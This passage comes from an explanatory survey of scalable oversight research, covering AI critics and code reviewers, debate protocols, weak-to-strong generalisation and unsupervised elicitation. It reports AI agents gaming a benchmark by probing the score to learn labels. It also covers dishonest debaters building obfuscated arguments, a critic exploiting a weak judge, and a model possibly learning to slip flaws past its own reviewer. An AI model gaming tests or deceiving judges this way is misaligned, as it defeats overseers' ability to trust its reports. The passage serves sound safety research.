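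CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT's training data, most of which was not code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much critiques help people judge answers, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But it shows that a critic can direct people's attention to answers worth reviewing again.

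CriticGPT also invented bugs, and the critiques that caught the most real bugs tended to contain the most invented ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. The system wrote 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a critique of two passages scores 1.5 and a critique of five passages scores 0.9. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, and the system picks the short critique. With λ = 0.3 they are 2.1 and 2.4, and it picks the long one. People working with CriticGPT improved on this trade-off. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, mostly because people deleted some of its comments. They still reported more invented bugs than people working alone.

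Nobody knows which value of λ would produce the best training signal. Finding out would require collecting judgements and training a new model for each value, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They did not train a code-writing model on assisted judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that it might not, because the critic could give people new, consistent biases. The code in the experiment was also short, and each bug was easy to locate. A real bug may depend on many lines in several files.

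### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind calls this field "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the more common term, "scalable oversight", can also refer to supervising a very large number of outputs, each of which may be easy to judge. The newer term covers only ways of combining people and AI to supervise systems that may surpass human experts.

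Jain and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine human and AI judgement. In rater assistance, a person gives the verdict with help from an AI that points out flaws or does part of the work, as in the two OpenAI studies. In hybridisation, people and an AI rate items separately, and each item goes to whichever is expected to judge it more accurately.

To test hybridisation, they built an AI that checks facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It rated each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with that verdict, so if 45 of 50 valid ratings agreed, its confidence was 90%. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and had people rate the other sentences. This was more accurate than using either the AI or people for every sentence, and giving the people the right kind of assistance improved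 accuracy further.

People have very different roles in the two forms, because hybridisation drops the principle that a person always makes the judgement. In the experiment, people decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and the AI's verdict was final for the other 85%.

### What laboratories use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented production use of scalable oversight protocols at a frontier laboratory. Readers can compare this finding with the laboratories' own reports.

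In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into the process people use to label its training data. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. By then OpenAI had trained a successor that can read a whole codebase and run code. It reviews every code change proposed within the company, and as of October 2025 it also reviewed more than 100,000 outside changes a day. When it comments, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time.

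Because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, OpenAI accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Say an engineer needs one hour to check a comment, and loses another half hour if it's a false alarm. A bug that would waste ten hours if missed is then worth reporting if the reviewer is more than about 14% sure of it. A bug that would waste only one hour isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain.

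In training, OpenAI instead uses automated checks that catch as many errors as possible, and tolerates false alarms. It keeps these checks separate from the reviewer that engineers see, partly because a code-writing model that learned to satisfy a shared checker might pick up habits that make reviews worse. The published account describes AI helping people review code and AI checks helping to train the model, but it doesn't describe using people's AI-assisted verdicts as rewards. However, Trębacz said in a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that engineers' responses to the reviewer could provide extra training signal for recursive reward modelling.

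Anthropic also uses AI reviewers on nearly every code change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that these reviewers raised the share of changes that receive substantive comments from 16% to 54%, while people still decided on approval. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* says that Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code and is also the primary reviewer, with engineers responsible for final approval. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now bases human approval on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

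Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that people's ratings are used today to train and evaluate AI raters. Their experiment with assisted raters used paid participants from an online platform and was not part of training a product.

These reports contradict the October paper if "scalable oversight" includes any AI system that helps people judge AI output, since OpenAI and Anthropic now use such systems in their daily work. But none of the reports describes the full loop, in which AI-assisted human verdicts train a stronger model that then helps with the next round, so the paper's claim holds if the term means only that loop.

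### Is judging still easier?

The spread of AI-written code casts doubt on the original assumption. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that senior engineers could once read code faster than juniors could write it. Coding agents now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team, argues that checking whether code does what its user intended is now harder than producing it. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

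OpenAI's measurements seem to show the opposite. Its AI reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation the code-writing model had needed. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not show how many bugs both the reviewer and people had missed. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as its computation was reduced.

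These findings are compatible because each comes from a different comparison. OpenAI compared an AI that checks code with an AI that writes it. Osmani compared a person who reads code with an AI that writes it. Leike and colleagues were considering one person who could either judge a result or try to produce it. Judging may still be easier than doing for any one person or model, even as people fall far behind the models. Critics help by reducing what a person has to read, but the person then sees mostly what the critics have selected.

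Checking the critic can also be slow. Trębacz recalls first thinking that some comments on her own code were wrong, then realising after an hour's work that they were correct. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to assess comments, but even they found this hard for code they didn't maintain. Trębacz has also seen colleagues begin to rely on the critic and treat its approval as a sign that code is safe.

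OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the model could learn to write code whose flaws its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly, so they compare how the reviewer performs on human-written and AI-written code. Code authors act on 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by AI. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the model has not yet learned to get flawed code past its own reviews.

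## Debate: two models argue before a judge

In debate, two models argue about the answer to a question and criticise each other's arguments. A judge decides who wins, and each model gains only what the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while trying to understand iterated amplification better. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a judge can settle a question by following a single line of argument, even when the full argument is far too long to read.

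### The protocol

Researchers usually call the two debaters Alice and Bob. A debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, for example +1 and −1.

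The debaters' rewards add up to zero, so if both told the same false story, either would gain by exposing it. If developers instead rewarded both for appearing honest, the two could settle on such a story. The debaters also choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a lie, and both may give the same answer.

Developers can train one model to play both sides, which keeps the sides equally strong. They can also use a reward model to predict most of the verdicts. After training, they can take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate.

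Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

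The judge sees only one of the many debates that Alice and Bob could have had. This debate is evidence about the others because each debater chose the best available reply at every turn. If Bob had known a stronger objection, he would have used it. Similarly, the score of one game between two professional Go players gives an amateur some evidence about who is better, even if the amateur doesn't understand the moves.

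### A million claims and a path of 20 steps

Suppose Alice says that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. The true number is 82,025. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a million. Irving and colleagues describe a debate that settles this kind of question by repeated halving:

1. Alice says how many primes lie in each half of the range: 43,390 in the lower half and 38,636 in the upper half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 82,026.
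2. Bob says that the count for the upper half is false. (The true count is 38,635.)
3. Alice splits the upper half in the same way, and Bob again points to the false count.

Because Alice's total is wrong, at every step at least one of her two counts must be wrong. After 20 halvings, only one number is left. If Alice puts the extra prime in the upper half every time, that number is 1,048,575. She must now claim that it is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't because it ends in 5.

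The full argument contains more than a million claims, one for each number, but the judge has checked only 20 sums and one of those claims. A range of about a trillion numbers (2⁴⁰) would take only 40 steps. If Alice had given the true total and true counts, every challenge from Bob would have led to a true claim.

### The comparison with complexity classes

Irving and colleagues analyze debate using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, and give the models unlimited computing power. Polynomial time means that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length n of the question, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 10³⁰.

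| What the judge hears | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those the judge can answer alone | P |
| One adviser's answer | Those where the judge can check a correct answer after someone else finds it | NP |
| A debate with optimal play | Those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

Finding a round trip through a network, which is hard to do but easy to check, is an NP problem. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as problems such as counting primes, playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

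Debate reaches PSPACE because each turn adds another "there is" or "for every", as each level of helpers does in recursive reward modelling. Alice wins if there is a statement she can make such that, for every reply from Bob, there is a further statement that defeats it, and so on. Every PSPACE problem can take this form, with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length. Irving and colleagues use this comparison to argue that a weak judge need not, in theory, limit what models can learn from the training signal, though they don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

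### What optimal play assumes

Under optimal play, each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. In the prime number example, Bob knew the true count for every range. He needed to, because choosing the wrong half even once could have led to a true claim and a win for Alice.

The judge also has to get the last step right, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that the judge doesn't accept, even though both debaters do. Irving and colleagues expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit the result, but they leave it to experiments to show whether people are above that threshold.

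Finally, training has to bring the models close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe one possible failure, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to refute lies, so that one can start lying again and win for a while. Experiments so far have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports having to limit the length of the critic's output to stop it exploiting a weak AI judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made people more accurate but did not reliably help weaker AI judges.

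### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics questions, with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

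They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors apart from 1 and itself. She picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that there is no such factor below X and that there is none above X. Bob knows that at least one subclaim is false, but he would have to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one, and to keep doing so as Alice splits the ranges further. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim.

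Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments like it. But the false arguments about physics looked much like honest ones. To build a false argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then defends that subclaim the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

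Checking steps at random doesn't help the judge much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and nobody knows which one. A judge who checks 10 steps has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The other 99% of the time, all 10 steps pass, just as they would in a sound argument. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. A dishonest Bob can also claim that a sound argument must have a flaw somewhere. A judge who believes this complaint will reject sound arguments, but ignoring it means accepting false ones.

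The odds are much better if a few false steps can't overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, 10 random checks would find a false step at least 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search. They believe that many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument, since experts often rely on experience they can't break into steps a layperson could check. The same problem affects iterated amplification, where a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably.

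### Doubly-efficient debate

If Alice writes out every step, Bob can find a single flaw by reading them all. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turns this into a formal guarantee. If answering the question takes T steps, an honest debater can win with work roughly proportional to T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. In the 1,000-step example, Bob names the false step and the judge checks only that one.

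The protocol can also handle questions that people disagree about. Suppose Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, researchers put the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

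The original proposal left open how to handle chance events. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater could choose noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to an extremely unlikely outcome. In the 2023 protocol, each debater supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the sum decides the event, so a dishonest debater can't steer it if the other is honest.

For questions with uncertain judgements, the guarantee requires that small changes in people's opinions don't add up to a large change in the answer. If no judgement's probability changes by more than a small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most a constant K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 independent "yes" judgements. If each has a probability of 99.9%, all of them are "yes" 37% of the time. At 99.8%, this falls to 14%. A change of 0.1 percentage points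 in each judgement moves the result by 23 points, so K is at least 230.

The number of human judgements grows with K², and even a constant number can be large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples for a single disputed judgement. The proof establishes how the number of judgements grows, but is not designed to keep it low.

The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that Alice can write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short. Alice would then have to split the question and expand only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

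### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still have Alice, the prover, split her claim into subclaims, but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Instead Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and how these probabilities fit together. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she was right about the direction.

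Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gets little reward. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point.

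The proof shows that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting, on average across many questions, even when she obfuscates. He can do this with computing effort comparable to hers if she splits each claim into only a few parts. Each additional part multiplies the bound on his effort by more than eight.

An honest Alice can win if she knows whether each subclaim is true and her argument is stable. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could defeat her by casting a little doubt on many subclaims at once. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or one sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of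 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each can be enough to overturn it.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when she is right. This protects against false claims but makes debate less useful. A mathematical proof is unstable in this sense because one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require a Lean proof for mathematical subclaims and use debate for subclaims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which three of them corrected in the July 2026 version.

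The guarantee has two other weaknesses. It holds only on average, so the judge may still favour the wrong side on a particular question. Bob's winning strategy can also depend in complicated ways on Alice's, which makes training harder. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses with a simpler protocol. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion.

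For example, suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim. If most papers do not, she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all papers, so checking a random paper from those she counts as support will reveal an error with a probability of at least (1/6) / (2/3), or one in four. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, one miscounted paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. Under the protocol, she loses because her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

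In an argument with d levels, each debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose there are three levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and ρ is 4. The full argument then has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 200 debates have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. Bob can catch the lie without knowing which subclaims are false. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

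Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. This limit counts both the judgements that Bob has to predict and those that the judge makes. If a conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 separate steps, ρ is 1,000, and Bob and the judge together need on the order of 1,000 checks. Obfuscation remains a problem for such conclusions unless Alice can find a more robust argument.

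### How much the judge has to read

Judging a debate takes much less work if Bob can always find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more for the gate's output and its two inputs.

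For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around 20 for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is an order-of-magnitude figure, because their general bound also depends on the size of the circuit that does the final check. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound is 43 bits.

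The judge in the proof is a program with fixed rules, so these bits are not human opinions. In the example, 20 of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look. Bob always finds the false gate because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, or if some of the queries were about human values.

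### When the person makes a mistake

The proofs for doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues define the correct answer as whatever follows from the judgements people would give. If people share a misconception, the protocol can work perfectly and still lead to a false conclusion. The 2023 proof allows for people who disagree with one another, but leaves open what happens when they are wrong about some questions.

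Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead assume that a claim is true or false whatever the person decides, and that the person may get a check wrong. In their method, one model defends a claim and the person questions it, so it is not a debate between two models. For example, an organiser might check selected speakers and rooms to test the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. They prove an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model says, and a lower limit on the chance of accepting a true one if the model is honest.

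Suppose each check, done properly, exposes a false claim 25% of the time, and the person gets 1% of checks wrong. A false claim then passes each check at most 76% of the time, and 17 checks bring the chance of accepting it below 1%. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes all 17 at least 84% of the time. If the person gets 5% of checks wrong, it takes 21 checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, and the chance of accepting a true claim could fall as low as 34%.

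Smaller checks can help if people make far fewer mistakes on them. But someone has to establish the error rates for each use, and those rates have to hold however the conversation goes. If the person consistently misreads one kind of evidence and the model steers the conversation towards it, the real error rate could exceed the assumed one. The method also applies only to claims that are either true or false. It could test whether a transit plan's costs add up, but not decide how much the interests of future residents should count.

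## Training on weak labels or AI feedback with little human judgement

Amplification, assisted evaluation and debate all help people judge hard problems. Some researchers think people may not need to judge these problems at all. A capable model might learn the right behaviour from labels that are partly wrong, or from correct labels on easy problems only, and then generalise to problems that nobody can label. Alternatively, people could write general principles and leave an AI judge to apply them to each case.

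### Eliciting what a model already knows

The case for relying on generalisation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text before anyone trains it for a particular job. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what the user asked. Developers then need labels only to show which of its abilities the model should use, and labels with some mistakes can do that. Similarly, a fluent English speaker who sees sentences sorted into grammatical and ungrammatical piles will soon see how they were sorted, even if a few are in the wrong pile.

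Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They could not observe people supervising a superhuman model, so they put a small model in the person's place:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on these labels.
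3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy served as the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

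The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Strengthening the student's confidence in its own answers. For the widest gap in size, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. |
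| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first, without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The last task is the reward-modelling step of RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded from the poor result on this task that ordinary RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

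Later theory supports the idea that weak-to-strong generalisation depends heavily on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that pretraining is necessary for it, using a simplified mathematical model of pretraining. Its experiments used hundreds of pretraining checkpoints, but mostly covered reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

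Training rewards the student for reproducing the labels, including the wrong ones, so with unlimited data it should eventually copy its supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before the student had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits consistent with this: the supervisor has to be accurate and give realistic probabilities, and too much training on its labels makes the student worse.

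One reply to this objection is that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence method in the table reduced copying further, because it lets a student keep an answer that contradicts its label. Developers can also try to remove wrong labels before training.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct, then kept only the labels it rated most reliable. They trained the network on questions with known answers and applied it to other benchmarks in the same format. In one test, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion on multiple-choice questions, mostly about science.

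| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6% |
| Strong model before training | 79.4% |
| Strong model trained on unfiltered weak labels | 86.0% |
| Strong model trained on filtered weak labels | 87.1% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 87.0% |

Filtering therefore closed the small gap that weak labels had left. It worked less well when the format changed, for example when a network trained on multiple-choice questions had to rate solutions to chess puzzles.

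The same figures show that PGR can overstate how well a method works. The unfiltered labels give a PGR of 97%, but the strong model would have had a PGR of 78% before learning from any label, because it was much better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained strong model, and by that measure the unfiltered labels recover 87%. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that on many of their language tasks, showing the largest models five worked examples did about as well as training them, so these abilities were easy to elicit.

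### Whether human mistakes are different

A small model's mistakes may be a poor stand-in for human ones. Large models are trained on so much human writing that they can predict what people will say, including their misconceptions. This training does much less to teach them what a small model gets wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 answers and a common misconception makes 100 of the labels wrong. A model that gives true answers matches 900 labels, while a model that predicts what the raters would say matches all 1,000. Collecting more labels of the same kind only increases the apparent advantage of predicting the raters.

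Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this problem may have inflated their results. They add that their strong models' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. A future model's superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text, which could make it harder to elicit.

The researchers partly answer both points. In early experiments with artificial supervisors, mistakes that were easy to copy did weaken generalisation, but the confidence method could still help. They also had AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervise a model that had learned from unlabelled images, and the student did much better than AlexNet. A more direct test would have eight-year-olds label data for the strongest models, and the researchers suggest something close to this.

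### Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

Developers can avoid many wrong labels by using only problems that people can label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that even people who have a PhD or are studying for one get some specialised physics questions wrong up to 40% of the time. They trained or prompted models with easy questions, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. Easy examples usually gave 70–100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones cost more to collect or contained more labelling errors. The benefit may begin to shrink when the difficulty gap is large enough.

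Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to judging by training reward models on competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels and using them to score solutions at every level. When a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and the reward model helped select an answer, the system scored 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. A plain majority vote among 256 solutions from a model of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, scored at most 46.0%. The reward models generalized to harder problems better than the models that wrote the solutions.

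More recent results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models. They divided each benchmark into ten bands, trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bands. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up worse than before training.

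The two sets of findings are about different kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used measures of what people find hard, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues measured what models find hard, and found that it barely correlates with what people find hard. In one mathematics benchmark, the correlation between a problem's number of reasoning steps and its difficulty for models was −0.08. Human difficulty matters more for oversight, because developers want to train models on problems people can check and then use them on problems people can't. But the problems that people find easy to check may include few that models get wrong.

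Training can transfer less well to a new format than to harder problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods carried over from easy problems to harder ones of the same form, such as from three-step plans to five-step plans. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, training brought almost no benefit and sometimes did harm. A transit plan is harder than a school mathematics problem and also very different in form.

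### Labels from a model's own consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a supervisor altogether. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. It gives each set the score

α × predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two. Predictability is high when the model can infer each label from all the others. A contradiction occurs when, for example, two different answers to one sum are both labelled correct. Without this second part, the method could raise the score by giving every example the same label.

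Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It fixes any contradictions that result and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck too early.

On mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they did better than models trained on labels from paid raters. The method was also tested on guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, a task where models are far better than people. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On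 average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, the one used in production for Claude 4 Opus.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why this works. Many rules can fit a small number of correct labels, and coherence under the pretrained model helps to choose among them. The most coherent answers also take the least extra information to describe, given what the model has already learned.

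The method can't find a concept that the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems containing the word "sun". When the model was asked only which poem was better, the method did no better than chance. People may therefore still have to supply preferences that a model can't work out from text.

It can also settle on the wrong concept. If another feature of the answers, such as a formal tone, stands out more than their truth, the labels may consistently track that feature instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found this problem in all the prompting and probing methods it tested, including ones trained on easy examples. Combining several predictors only partly helped. The methods were also often overconfident about questions of value with no single correct answer. Such failures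 could go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels.

### AI agents as weak-to-strong researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on this kind of task.

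In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. After five more days, AI agents had reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right on 70% of similar examples, while the strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. B's overall probability is then

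(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%,

so the method leans towards B despite the label. It trains the student on these corrected labels, then uses the student's answers to correct them again.

The 97% probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, see the resulting PGR, and select whatever happened to work on that test. Some also cheated. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Others changed their prediction for a single example and watched the score to learn its correct label. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

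Tests on other data are better evidence. The agents' best method had a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, where it still recovered twice as much as the best human-tuned method. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened results on code. The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, because the model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers tried only a simple way of eliciting those preferences.

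The agents also needed correct labels to calculate the PGR that guided their search. Developers would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope it also works on tasks without them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since used agents to find training methods that significantly reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured those failures, so the agents again had a score to work towards.

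### Constitutional AI

With AI feedback, people state what they want in general terms and a model judges the individual cases. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this approach at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles and started with a model that people had already trained to be helpful.

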